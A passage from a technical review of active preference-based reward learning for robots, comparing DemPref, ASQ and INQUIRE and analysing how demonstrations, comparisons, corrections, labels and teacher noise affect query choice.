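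In Jeon and colleagues' choice model, the learner divides by a sum over every trajectory the teacher could have shown, and that sum depends on the weights. DemPref's formula leaves the sum out, which avoids a difficult calculation but can make the learner update on a demonstration that carries no information. For example, if every possible path crosses the same stretch of rug, a demonstration gives no information about the rug's weight, because the teacher had no alternative. The formula still makes positive rug weights more likely.

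For a comparison, the learner multiplies its current belief $b(w)$ by the probability of the teacher's choice:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto b(w)\,\frac{\exp(w \cdot \Phi(\xi_a))}{\exp(w \cdot \Phi(\xi_1)) + \exp(w \cdot \Phi(\xi_2))}$$

Here $\xi_a$ is the trajectory the teacher picked. In some experiments the teacher could also answer "about equal". The model for this answer includes a threshold for the smallest difference a person notices. At the journal version's setting, a teacher who sees two equally good trajectories answers "about equal" 46% of the time. In simulation the extra option reduced the number of wrong answers.

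### Choosing a comparison the teacher can answer

The first version of DemPref chose its comparisons by volume removal. Let $p$ be the probability, averaged over the learner's belief, that the teacher picks the first trajectory. Picking the first trajectory removes a share $1-p$ of the belief before rescaling, and picking the second removes a share $p$. The expected removal is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

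which is largest when $p$ is one half. The score therefore depends only on how evenly the learner expects the answers to split. Two identical trajectories split them perfectly, which is why this useless query gets the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal works in practice because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck on some other pair first.

Information gain also accounts for how sure the teacher will be of the answer, as in their example of a household robot that asks about 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Suppose the teacher's reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the preferred speed, and the rationality coefficient is 1. The learner considers both answers equally likely whether it offers 4.9 and 5.1 or 2.5 and 7.5, so both pairs have the maximum volume-removal score. But the information gain is about 0.007 bits for the first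 pair and 0.74 bits for the second. A teacher with a preferred speed of 2, for example, can easily choose between 2.5 and 7.5 but is close to guessing between 4.9 and 5.1.

Participants in Bıyık and colleagues' user study found the information-gain questions easier. In the driving and object-tossing simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from these questions to the behaviour learned from volume removal, and they met fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. Simulated teachers made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones, so the advantage over choosing pairs at random was smaller, at least on that measure.

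*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* mentions later research in which easy questions could mislead people into thinking that the robot hadn't learned something when it had.

### When to stop asking

DemPref uses the gain-minus-cost rule described earlier, so it stops when every available comparison's cost exceeds its gain. If the learner fixes a set of questions in advance, their joint gain is at most the sum of their separate gains, so when each question's cost exceeds its gain, the same is true of the whole set. But a learner that chooses each question after hearing the previous answer can stop slightly too soon under this rule, as the example with four candidates showed.

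To test the rule, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that penalizes pairs differing in many features at once, since these are hard to interpret. The cost also includes a constant that determines how soon the questions stop. They tuned this constant on 100 simulated teachers so that questions stopped where accuracy had levelled off, then tested it on 100 others. The learner stopped close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest, which confirms that the rule works as intended when the constant is set well. All the teachers were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information justifies.

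The rule also evaluates only comparisons. DemPref ends the session when the best comparison is no longer worth requesting, without checking whether another demonstration would be.

### The argument for putting demonstrations first

According to the theorem in the journal version, when two sessions have the same number of demonstrations and comparisons, the one that starts with the demonstrations yields at least as much expected information about the weights as the one that ends with them.

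Write $I(w; D)$ for the information expected from the demonstrations $D$. Let $q^*$ be the answers to comparisons that the learner chose after seeing the demonstrations, and $\tilde q$ the answers to comparisons that it chose without them. The proof is one line:

$$I(w; D) + I(w; q^* \mid D) \;\geq\; I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde q \mid D) \;=\; I(w; \tilde q, D)$$

The left side is the total information when demonstrations come first. The right side is the total when comparisons come first, because the total information from a set of answers doesn't depend on the order in which the learner adds them up. The inequality in the middle holds if the learner chooses better questions when it can use the demonstrations to choose them.

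The proof assumes that the demonstrations would be the same whenever the teacher gave them. The journal version calls them passive, meaning that the robot doesn't influence what the teacher shows. This assumption is reasonable for recordings made before the session, but less so for a teacher who has just watched fifteen pairs of trajectories, noticed what the robot gets wrong, and can demonstrate that part of the task. It also fails if the learner can shape the demonstration, as Cakmak and Thomaz's robot did by moving its hand to where the teacher should start. The journal version acknowledges that once the learner can actively request several types of feedback, the best order may depend on how informative each type is and how much time or effort it takes.

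The inequality holds for a single comparison, since the learner picks the best one given what it knows. It doesn't necessarily hold for a series, because DemPref chooses each comparison greedily and can miss a series that is worth more in total. The proof would work if the learner planned all its comparisons together. This gap in the proof probably matters little in most sessions, but it makes the theorem weaker than its wording suggests.

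A more practical limitation is that the theorem doesn't show whether the demonstrations were worth the teacher's effort, because both sessions in it include them. A learner that began with a few comparisons might not need a demonstration at all.

Finally, the learner calculates expected information from its own model of the teacher, so it still counts a misleading demonstration as informative. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık's thesis, gives several reasons why demonstrations can mislead. The teacher may lack the expertise to control the robot. People can also be consistently too cautious or too bold in risky situations, and research on driving suggests that they want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. More demonstrations won't correct such a bias, but comparisons can, because the teacher judges what the robot does. Random errors can also change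 whether demonstrations should come before comparisons, as a later section on noise explains.

The journal version also tested the order of demonstrations and comparisons in four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions each. The learner received one demonstration either before or after 15 comparisons. Putting the demonstration first gave slightly more accurate weights in every task. Leaving out the demonstration reduced accuracy much more, especially early on. The simulated teacher gave only one demonstration because the order hardly mattered with more. That demonstration was the highest-reward trajectory in a pool of 500,000 candidate comparisons, which a person steering an arm from a keyboard could not match. The evidence for including a demonstration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for putting it first.

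### What one demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues measured how much demonstrations reduced the number of comparisons needed in three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. A program with known reward weights simulated the teacher, and they ran each condition eight times. The table shows how many comparisons the learner needed to reach the same accuracy in each condition.

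| Task | With one demonstration | Without a demonstration | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Landing | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Reaching | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one. They helped in the landing task, but in the driving task they helped only during the first ten comparisons. In the reaching task they did worse than one demonstration but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce with the arm. Several poor demonstrations make the learner confident in a region away from the true weights, and the comparisons then have to correct this error.

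A variant of DemPref is meant to limit the damage from a poor demonstration. The learner shows the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the teacher ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next query. In the landing task, ten of these queries did as well as about 20 standard queries when the demonstration was deliberately poor, and as well as about 15 when it was good. The variant reduces the number of queries, but ranking three trajectories takes more effort than choosing between two.

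### What people thought of it

Fifteen people, six of whom had experience in robotics, then taught a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Each person controlled the arm from a keyboard and used two systems. One system learned from five demonstrations, and the other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers so that a simulated teacher would get similar accuracy from both. Participants then watched the robot perform in a different layout from the one used for teaching.

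Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and would rather use DemPref to train a robot (p = 0.0201 for both). But they did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many had trouble steering the arm and DemPref required only one demonstration. Several complained about the wait for each comparison, which took about 45 seconds to generate, or more than 11 minutes over 15 comparisons. One participant found it hard to tell what they were being asked in the comparisons.

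The robot that learned only from demonstrations did surprisingly badly and often didn't try to reach the goal. It had often learned to avoid the block too strongly, and in one test layout the block stood closer to the robot. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied teaching layouts would have helped. The study is good evidence that one demonstration and some comparisons can beat five demonstrations in a single layout. It can't show that demonstrations should come first, because nobody answered comparisons before giving a demonstration. It also used volume removal, so it may understate how easy the comparisons could be to answer.

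### Requesting a demonstration of what is unclear

DemPref's argument for switching to comparisons assumes that later demonstrations would be like the earlier ones. The learner in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead identifies which features the earlier demonstrations left unclear, names them in words, and requests demonstrations that address them.

The paper's example is a robot that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The learner can't tell whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. The model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient. When the laptop's coefficient is near zero, the demonstrations are about equally likely whatever the laptop's true weight, so they contain almost no information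 about it.

The method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying or ASQ, looks at how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Features that the teacher attends to tend to vary little. To learn what counts as a lot of variation for a given feature, the designers first simulate teachers who attend to it and teachers who ignore it. The learner then scores every possible set $U$ of unclear features by

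$$P(U \mid \sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_k^2) \propto P(U) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$, and $o_i$ is 0 if the feature belongs to $U$ and 1 if it doesn't. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. A language model therefore first discards features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

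After the new demonstrations, the learner uses each batch only to learn about the features that the teacher was probably attending to. Otherwise it could misinterpret a demonstration in which the teacher focuses on the laptop but lets the cup tilt a little. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, ASQ learned faster than learners that asked about random features when only one feature was unclear. With two unclear features, it still learned faster, but how much faster varied with the pair.

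### Twelve people and a Franka arm

Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a Franka robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Everyone knew the four aims: keep the mug upright, stay low, avoid the laptop and avoid people. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two unclear features under three conditions. The robot either just asked for a demonstration, showed its current best attempt first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The experimenters supplied the right feature each time, so the study tested how the robot asked for demonstrations, not whether it could detect which feature was unclear.

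| | Plain request | Robot's attempt shown | Feature named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Naming the feature gave a significantly better reward than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the improvement was small. The differences in workload, time and preference were not significant. Some participants liked knowing where to focus their effort. Others found it easier to fix an attempt they could see, and one said naming the feature made them think harder about how to convey the correction.

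The improvement depended on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. When it treated all features equally, the demonstrations given after the robot named a feature also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. A real learner could justify that weighting only after naming the feature, since otherwise it wouldn't know what the teacher was attending to. So the request helped mostly because the learner then knew how to interpret the demonstrations, and there is only weak evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better.

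The measurements in the appendix to *Robots That Know What to Ask* are consistent with this. When the robot named distance from the laptop or the person as the feature, people on average kept the arm barely any farther away. They also differed more from one another. Some took the request to mean "show me a safe working distance", and others "stay as far away as you can". The appendix suggests showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

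Even so, targeted requests undermine the premise that a demonstration is equally useful whenever it comes. The learner can identify an unclear feature only after seeing some demonstrations, so its most useful request may come later in the session. In the sixteen-candidate example, a second demonstration added nothing because an error-free teacher would repeat the same path. Real teachers neglect some features the first time, and a request can direct their attention to those features. This is a reason to keep demonstrations available after the comparisons begin, but it doesn't weaken the case for opening with one. The results for untargeted requests also support DemPref's caution about repeating demonstrations, since three more of these demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

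Merker and colleagues didn't test targeted demonstrations against comparisons, so it is still unclear which works better. A comparison between two trajectories that differ mainly in their distance from the laptop would address the same uncertainty, and DemPref already favours such pairs because it penalises questions that are hard to interpret. A feature query might take less effort than either. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the unclear feature matters and skip the demonstration if the teacher says no.

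## INQUIRE: one score for four kinds of question

DemPref's designers fix the order of the questions before the session begins. In INQUIRE, the learner chooses the type of question on every turn, picking from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and binary labels. Fitzgerald and colleagues chose these four to match the archetypes of teaching that Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) identified in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*: showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating.

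INQUIRE scores every query by its information gain about the reward weights. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm to optimise a general form of information gain across several types of feedback. An earlier learner, built by Bullard and colleagues in 2018, also chose among types, but its score measured how sharply a set of classifiers separated objects. To compute information gain, INQUIRE needs the probability of each possible answer, and most of its strengths and weaknesses come from how it calculates these probabilities.

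### How the learner picks a question

At the start of each turn, the robot must ask its question from its current state. The learner has $M$ unit-length weight vectors, whose spread represents its belief. These vectors are random before the first question. The learner then generates $N$ trajectories from the current state by choosing actions at random. It uses these samples in place of all the trajectories the robot could perform or the teacher could demonstrate, since the full set may be infinite.

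Next the learner computes the exponentiated reward of every trajectory under every weight vector, and arranges the results in a table with one entry for each pair of trajectories $t$ and $t'$ and each weight vector $w$:

$$E_{t,t',w} = \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(t'))$$

Each entry depends only on $t'$, so it is the same for every $t$. Adding the table to a copy with $t$ and $t'$ swapped therefore gives the denominator for every possible comparison at once. The learner can get the answer probabilities for all four types of question from this one table by adding and dividing.

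With 100 sampled trajectories, the learner can ask the teacher to compare any of 4,950 pairs, correct any of the 100 trajectories, or label any of them. It has only one possible demonstration query. The learner estimates the information gain of each query with the formula from the first section, averaging over its $M$ weight vectors. It then takes the query with the highest gain from each type, divides that gain by the logarithm of the type's cost, and asks the query with the highest ratio. The designer can ignore cost by giving every type the same cost.

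### Four sets of probabilities from the same numbers

To see how the types differ, suppose there are only three trajectories, A, B and C, and their exponentiated rewards under one weight vector are 6, 3 and 1.

| Query | Possible answers and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Demonstration from this state | A 0.60, B 0.30, C 0.10 |
| Comparison of A and B | A 0.67, B 0.33 |
| Correction of C | to A 0.86, to B 0.75, left as C 0.50 |
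| Label for A | yes 0.75, no 0.25 |

For the demonstration, each trajectory's probability is its share of the total of 10. For the comparison, it is the trajectory's share of the combined total for the two shown, so A gets 6 out of 9. For the correction, the learner pairs the trajectory it proposed with each possible replacement separately, which gives 6 out of 7 for A and 3 out of 4 for B.

The label takes an extra step. Callaghan (2023), one of INQUIRE's designers, gives the derivation in his thesis, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*. The learner compares the chance that the teacher would have demonstrated the proposed trajectory with the average chance for the others. After simplification, the probability of a yes is

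$$P(\text{yes} \mid q, w) = \frac{e_q}{e_q + \bar e}$$

where $e_q$ is the exponentiated reward of the proposed trajectory and $\bar e$ is the mean over all the others. For A that is 6 out of 6 + 2. In effect, the learner expects the teacher to judge A against an average alternative, although the exponential makes that average depend mostly on the best alternatives.

### Learning from the answer

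Once the teacher answers, the learner doesn't multiply its old belief by the probability of the new answer, as a Bayesian learner would. It keeps a list $F$ of all the answers so far and looks for the weights that make the whole list most likely:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \prod_{c \in F} \frac{\sum_{t \in c^+} \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(t))}{\sum_{t \in c^+ \cup\, c^-} \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(t))}$$

Here $c^+$ is the set of trajectories accepted under the teacher's answer, and $c^-$ is the set rejected. For a comparison, $c^+$ contains the trajectory the teacher picked and $c^-$ contains the other. For a demonstration, $c^+$ contains the trajectory the teacher showed and $c^-$ contains every other sampled trajectory.

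The search uses gradient ascent, which means taking many small steps in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. When an answer accepts a single trajectory, its contribution to each step is

$$\beta\,\Big(\Phi(c^+) - \sum_{t} p_w(t)\,\Phi(t)\Big)$$

where the sum runs over all the options and $p_w(t)$ is the probability that the current weights give to option $t$. The step moves the weights towards the features of the option the teacher chose and away from the features they had predicted. If the teacher chose the path with less dirt and the weights predicted an even chance, the weight on dirt falls. Once the weights predict the choice almost perfectly, the answer has almost no further effect.

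The learner repeats this search from $M$ random starting points and averages the resulting vectors to get its estimate. The same vectors represent its belief on the next turn. If every search ran to the end, many of the vectors would end up nearly identical, and the learner would appear certain whether or not the answers justified it. Callaghan reports that the designers stopped each search early, at a loose threshold of $10^{-3}$, to keep the vectors apart. They used a strict threshold of $10^{-6}$ only when measuring the learner's accuracy.

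This shortcut simplifies the update, but it makes the learner's uncertainty depend partly on when the search stops, which can affect the choice of feedback type. A looser threshold could keep INQUIRE's belief wide for longer and delay a switch like the one in the sixteen-candidate example, even if the teacher gave the same answers.

### Four simulated tasks

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four tasks with simulated teachers.

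| Task | What the learner has to find | What a "trajectory" is |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter estimation | 8 weights | A guess at the weights themselves |
| Linear dynamical system | 8 weights, on distance from a goal pose and on control effort | A path produced by a series of controls |
| Lunar Lander | 4 weights, on angle, velocity, distance from the pad and final position | A descent towards the pad |
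| Pizza topping placement | 4 weights, on a topping's position and its spacing from the nearest other topping | The position of the next topping |

Parameter estimation is the most abstract task. The reward of a guess is the cosine of the angle between the guess and the true weights, so a perfect guess earns 1 and a guess at right angles to them earns 0. In a comparison, the teacher picks which of two guesses is closer to the true weights. Fitzgerald and colleagues disabled demonstrations in this task because a demonstration would reveal the true weights to the learner. In the pizza task, the teacher wants evenly spaced toppings on the left half only.

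Each method had ten sessions of 20 questions in each condition. In one condition the robot started from a new state for every question, and in the other it asked all 20 from the same state. Parameter estimation has no states, so it belongs with the same-state tests.

Fitzgerald and colleagues measured accuracy by the angle between the estimated weights and the true ones, divided by 180 degrees. They also used the estimated weights to plan behaviour in ten test states and scored it from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The two measures can differ because inaccurate weights can still lead to the same behaviour as the true ones.

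The INQUIRE paper compared its method with four learners that each used a single query type, and with a version of DemPref that asked for three demonstrations and then for comparisons chosen by volume removal.

According to the thesis, the test program draws the true weights once and keeps them for all ten sessions, while the start states and the learner's initial guesses vary. The spread between sessions therefore shows how much chance affects the results for one teacher, but gives little information about teachers with different preferences.

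### Which types it chose

When all feedback types had the same cost, INQUIRE requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions in parameter estimation and comparisons after that. In the other three tasks, it requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though in Lunar Lander it occasionally requested another demonstration.

A comparison can provide at most one bit of information, while a demonstration chosen from a hundred trajectories could in principle provide more than six. With no penalty for cost, INQUIRE still chose comparisons after a single demonstration. The expected information gain from a second demonstration must therefore have been less than one bit, because the first had already made it fairly predictable.

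This is also DemPref's order, with one demonstration instead of three. A designer who knew about DemPref could have fixed the order in advance and skipped the calculation. The calculation is still useful when nobody knows the right order for a new task, such as parameter estimation, which has no demonstrations and so isn't covered by DemPref's rule. But in three of the four tasks, the choices made without costs give little reason to think that the feedback type needs to depend on the answers.

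When costs ranged from 5 for a label to 20 for a demonstration, INQUIRE used a wider mix of feedback types and requested many more labels. It requested the labels at the start for the linear dynamical system, in the middle for parameter estimation, and at scattered points for Lunar Lander. A fixed order would be much harder to specify for these sessions, so they are the better argument for calculating the type on each turn. However, the costs were illustrative, and different ones would have produced a different mix.

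### Why repeated start states make demonstrations useless

INQUIRE's advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same state. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this to the effect in the sixteen-candidate example, where a second demonstration from the same state added nothing.

Comparisons don't have this problem, as the example of the robot crossing a room with a rug shows. Suppose the teacher's penalty for each extra metre of walking is one point, and the learner wants to know the penalty for stepping on the rug. From the robot's position, walking round the rug adds two metres. The teacher demonstrates the way round, so the rug penalty must be more than two points. Asking for another demonstration from the same position produces the same path and the same conclusion.

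With a comparison, the learner can learn more without moving the robot. It shows one path across the rug and another that takes a needlessly long way round, adding five metres. The teacher would not have demonstrated either path. If the teacher prefers the long way round, the penalty for crossing the rug must be more than five points, and if not, it is less. The learner can keep adjusting the length of the detour until it has a close estimate of the penalty.

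Moving the robot would make demonstrations useful again. If it starts where the way round adds five metres, a demonstration provides the same information as that comparison and may also reveal something about other features. The number of useful demonstrations therefore depends on how many different situations the robot encounters. A household robot that works in a new room every day has reason to keep requesting demonstrations, while an arm bolted to one workbench may need only one.

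INQUIRE cannot choose the state in which it asks for feedback. Fitzgerald and colleagues name this as a limitation and expect that choosing the state would improve learning. It probably affects demonstrations most, because the learner can choose which two trajectories to show in a comparison but has nothing to choose when it requests a demonstration. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) addresses this problem with a learner that looks for critical states in which to ask.

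### How well it learned

Fitzgerald and colleagues compared whole sessions by the area under each learning curve, which reflects early accuracy as well as final accuracy. If two learners finish with the same error but one got there after five questions and the other after fifteen, the first has the smaller area under its error curve. This measure suits a robot whose teacher might stop answering at any moment.

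| Measure | Result by area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Error in the weights | INQUIRE had the best average across all tasks |
| Quality of behaviour | INQUIRE had the best average across all tasks |
| Error against cumulative cost | INQUIRE had the best average across all tasks |

INQUIRE chose questions without regard to cost for the first two measures and used the cost-weighted rule for the third. It dominated the other methods when every question came from the same state. When the states changed, it led on average, so it may not have been the best method in every task.

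The results against single-type learners support mixing feedback types, particularly when the state doesn't change. A demonstration gives a quick start and comparisons stay informative after it, but neither type does both alone.

The comparison with DemPref is less helpful. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that adapting the type of feedback beats a fixed strategy, but their DemPref also differed from INQUIRE in other ways. It spent its first three questions on demonstrations, and the second and third were probably wasted when the state never changed. It also used volume removal, which *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* had already replaced with information gain. A fairer baseline would have asked for one demonstration and then used information gain to choose comparisons. In three of the four tasks, it would have asked nearly the same questions as INQUIRE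 did without costs, and it would probably have done about as well.

### Dividing by the logarithm of cost

INQUIRE divides a question's information by the logarithm of its cost, which can select a different question than dividing by the cost itself. Suppose the best demonstration provides 2.0 bits at a cost of 20, and the best label provides 0.8 bits at a cost of 5. With natural logarithms, the demonstration scores 2.0/3.00, or 0.67, and the label scores 0.8/1.61, or 0.50, so INQUIRE selects the demonstration. Dividing by the cost itself gives 0.10 for the demonstration and 0.16 for the label, so that rule would select the label.

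The next table shows how much more information than a label each of the other types has to provide before the learner prefers it.

| Type | Gain needed, dividing by cost | Gain needed, dividing by log cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison (cost 10) | 2 times a label's | 1.43 times a label's |
| Correction (cost 15) | 3 times a label's | 1.68 times a label's |
| Demonstration (cost 20) | 4 times a label's | 1.86 times a label's |

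The logarithm makes INQUIRE much more likely to request answers that take a lot of effort to give. A designer might want that if every interruption annoys the teacher, however short it is. Fitzgerald and colleagues give no reason for the logarithm. They describe the rule as maximising the ratio of information to cost, which is what plain division would do. Their cost graphs also plot accuracy against the total cost of the questions asked, so plain division was the natural rule to compare against, but they don't report that comparison.

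The score's dependence on the unit of cost, noted in the first section, is a more serious problem. Dividing every cost by four, so that a demonstration costs 5 and a label 1.25, changes nothing for the teacher. But the demonstration now needs 7.2 times the label's gain to be chosen, and in the example the learner switches to the label. If the designer instead multiplies every cost by 60, as when converting minutes to seconds, the demonstration needs only 1.24 times the label's gain.

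The rule fails for costs below 1, because their logarithms are negative. Suppose a demonstration takes 20 seconds and a label takes 5, and the designer enters these times in minutes, as 0.33 and 0.083. The demonstration then scores −1.82 and the label −0.32, so a query that conveys nothing would score zero and rank above both. Taking the logarithm of one plus the cost would avoid negative scores, but the ranking would still depend on the unit.

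The experiments use costs of 5 to 20, which avoid this failure, so the published results aren't affected, but it matters to anyone who replaces those costs with measured times. Plain division avoids the problem. Another option is to multiply the cost by a scale factor that makes it comparable with the gain, as *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) does in an information-gain baseline for COIL. The designer still has to choose the factor, but can adjust it to offset a change of unit.

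### Corrections may score too high

In the example with three trajectories, the probabilities for the correction add up to 2.11. They should add up to 1, as they do for the other three types, because the teacher will give exactly one answer.

The excess comes from pairing the proposed trajectory with each replacement separately. The 0.86 is the chance that the teacher would prefer A to C if those were the only two options, not the chance that the teacher would change C into A when free to change it into anything. With 100 trajectories and a very poor proposal, nearly all the alternatives would have a probability close to 1, and the total could approach 100.

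This does little harm when the learner updates its weights. The simulated teacher only returns corrections that are at least as good as the proposal, so "A is better than C" is a fair, if cautious, reading of the answer. It does cause a problem in the score, because the information-gain formula adds up a contribution from every possible answer and assumes that only one of them will occur.

An extreme case shows how large the error could be. Suppose the learner has two equally likely weight vectors that point in opposite directions, so any change that increases the reward under one decreases it under the other. The learner's uncertainty is one bit, so no question can provide more than one bit of information. A well-chosen comparison and a demonstration each score one bit. For a correction, each of the 99 alternatives to the proposed trajectory contributes half a bit, so the printed formula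 gives 49.5 bits.

If INQUIRE's program used this formula as written, it should have chosen corrections almost everywhere. It did choose them for the first 14 to 18 turns in parameter estimation. But in the other three tasks, without costs, it started with a demonstration and moved to comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with such inflated scores for corrections. The program may have rescaled the probabilities in a way the published equations leave out. Either way, the long run of corrections in parameter estimation is weak evidence that corrections are the best early question there.

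In the later experiments in his thesis, Callaghan divides by a total over all possible corrections, so the probabilities add up to 1. But if the teacher may turn the proposal into any trajectory, the probabilities are the same as for a demonstration, and the trajectory that the robot proposed no longer matters. With INQUIRE's costs, the learner would then never ask for a demonstration, because a correction would provide the same information at a cost of 15 instead of 20.

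A better model of corrections would make small changes more likely than large ones. The simulated teacher already favors small changes, because it picks the correction with the highest ratio of improvement to distance from the proposal. A learner that expected small corrections could learn less from having a poor proposal corrected than from a demonstration, and would therefore have a reason to choose its proposals carefully.

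### What a yes means

The learner and the simulated teacher also use different standards for labels. The teacher draws its own random sample of trajectories and approves the learner's proposal if it ranks in roughly the top quarter. The learner instead compares the proposal with an average dominated by the best trajectories, so it expects a stricter teacher.

For parameter estimation with eight weights, $\beta = 20$ and a large sample of random guesses, the learner's model gives a yes a probability above 50% only if the cosine between the guess and the true weights is above about 0.61. About 4% of random guesses are that good. The simulated teacher says yes to any guess with a cosine above about 0.26. A guess with a cosine of 0.4 therefore always gets a yes, although a learner that already had the right weights would give that answer a probability of about 1.4%.

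The learner takes approval even more literally when it updates on the answer. In the published definitions, a yes accepts the proposed trajectory and rejects all the others, exactly as if the teacher had demonstrated that trajectory. A no accepts all the other trajectories as a group, so it often has almost no effect. Suppose there are 100 trajectories and the teacher would demonstrate the proposed one 2% of the time. The learner puts the probability of a no at 33% when scoring the question but at 98% when learning from the answer, so a no gives it little evidence.

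These differences could make labels look less useful than they are, both for the learner that used only labels and for INQUIRE when costs led it to choose them. The obvious remedy is to have the learner estimate a threshold for approval along with the weights. People are likely to differ in how good a trajectory has to be before they say yes, so a learner with a fixed threshold would still misinterpret some people's labels.

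### A teacher who never slips

Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated teacher, unlike real people, makes no mistakes. It always picks the better trajectory in a comparison. To give a demonstration, it samples random trajectories and always picks the best one, though this may be far from what an expert could do.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also point out that mistakes are more harmful in some types of answer than in others. A poor demonstration may still complete the task and convey most of what the teacher wants, while a mistaken label conveys the opposite. They chose their single value of $\beta$ empirically and suggest that future versions use a separate value for each type.

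In parameter estimation, where $\beta = 20$, the learner assumes the teacher picks the better of two guesses 88% of the time when their rewards differ by 0.1, and makes a mistake only about once in 22,000 comparisons when they differ by 0.5. If the teacher presses the wrong button in the second case, the learner treats the answer as overwhelming evidence against the true weights.

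## When the teacher makes mistakes: how noise changes the best question

INQUIRE uses one rationality coefficient, $\beta$, for every query type. Ghosal and colleagues tested what happens when $\beta$ is wrong. Their learner chooses among demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, and estimates a separate $\beta$ for each. They found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when the teacher is noisy, and that a learner with the wrong $\beta$ may ask for the wrong type of feedback.

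### Three models of a fallible teacher

For a comparison, the learner uses the choice model from the first section, with two trajectories in the choice set. Its model of a demonstration is different. Ghosal and colleagues treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one at each step, because in a world with some randomness the teacher can't settle on an exact path in advance:

$$P(\xi \mid r, \beta) = \prod_{t} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s_t, a_t))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s_t, b))}$$

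Here $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the value of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then carrying on, and the sum runs over all the actions available in that state. Small error rates compound under this model, so a teacher who picks the best action 90% of the time gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 12% of the time.

For an emergency stop, the robot shows the trajectory it plans to follow and the teacher picks the step $t$ at which it should end:

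$$P(t \mid \xi, r, \beta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:t}))}{\sum_{k} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:k}))}$$

where $r(\xi_{0:t})$ is the reward collected up to that step. Suppose the four steps of a plan earn 1, 1, −2 and 1, so the running totals are 1, 2, 0 and 1. The best place to stop is after the second step. With $\beta = 5$, the learner expects the teacher to stop there 99% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ it expects this 53% of the time.

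This model assumes that the teacher has seen the whole plan, but someone who hits a stop button because the robot is about to knock over a lamp hasn't. The model in *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that situation, because the chance of a stop rises as the robot's bad moves accumulate.

### Fitting beta to a known reward

As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the learner can't identify $\beta$ from answers about an unknown reward unless something fixes the reward's scale. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves all the answer probabilities unchanged.

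Ghosal and colleagues therefore begin with a calibration stage. They show the teacher a reward function $r'$, such as a table of points for each colour of tile, and ask for feedback that serves that reward. Since the learner also knows $r'$, it can tell which answers are mistakes and how bad they are. It then picks the $\beta$ that makes the calibration answers $a_i$ most likely:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \Big[\beta\, r'(a_i) - \log \sum_{c \in C_i} \exp(\beta\, r'(c))\Big]$$

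Calibration uses four random rewards and five queries of each type per reward, which gives 20 answers per query type. The learner then gets five answers about the reward it has to learn.

Suppose the two trajectories in every calibration comparison differ in reward by 1. If the teacher picks the better one 15 times out of 20, the fitted $\beta$ is $\ln(15/5)$, or about 1.1. With 19 right answers, it is about 2.9. With 20, no value fits best, because raising $\beta$ always makes a perfect record more likely, so the designer has to set an upper limit. In simulation, the fitted values were off by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 for each of the three types.

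The learner uses $\beta$ to determine how far to move its belief after each answer. It also uses $\beta$ to estimate how much information each type of feedback would provide when it chooses the next query.

### Why too much trust does more harm than too little

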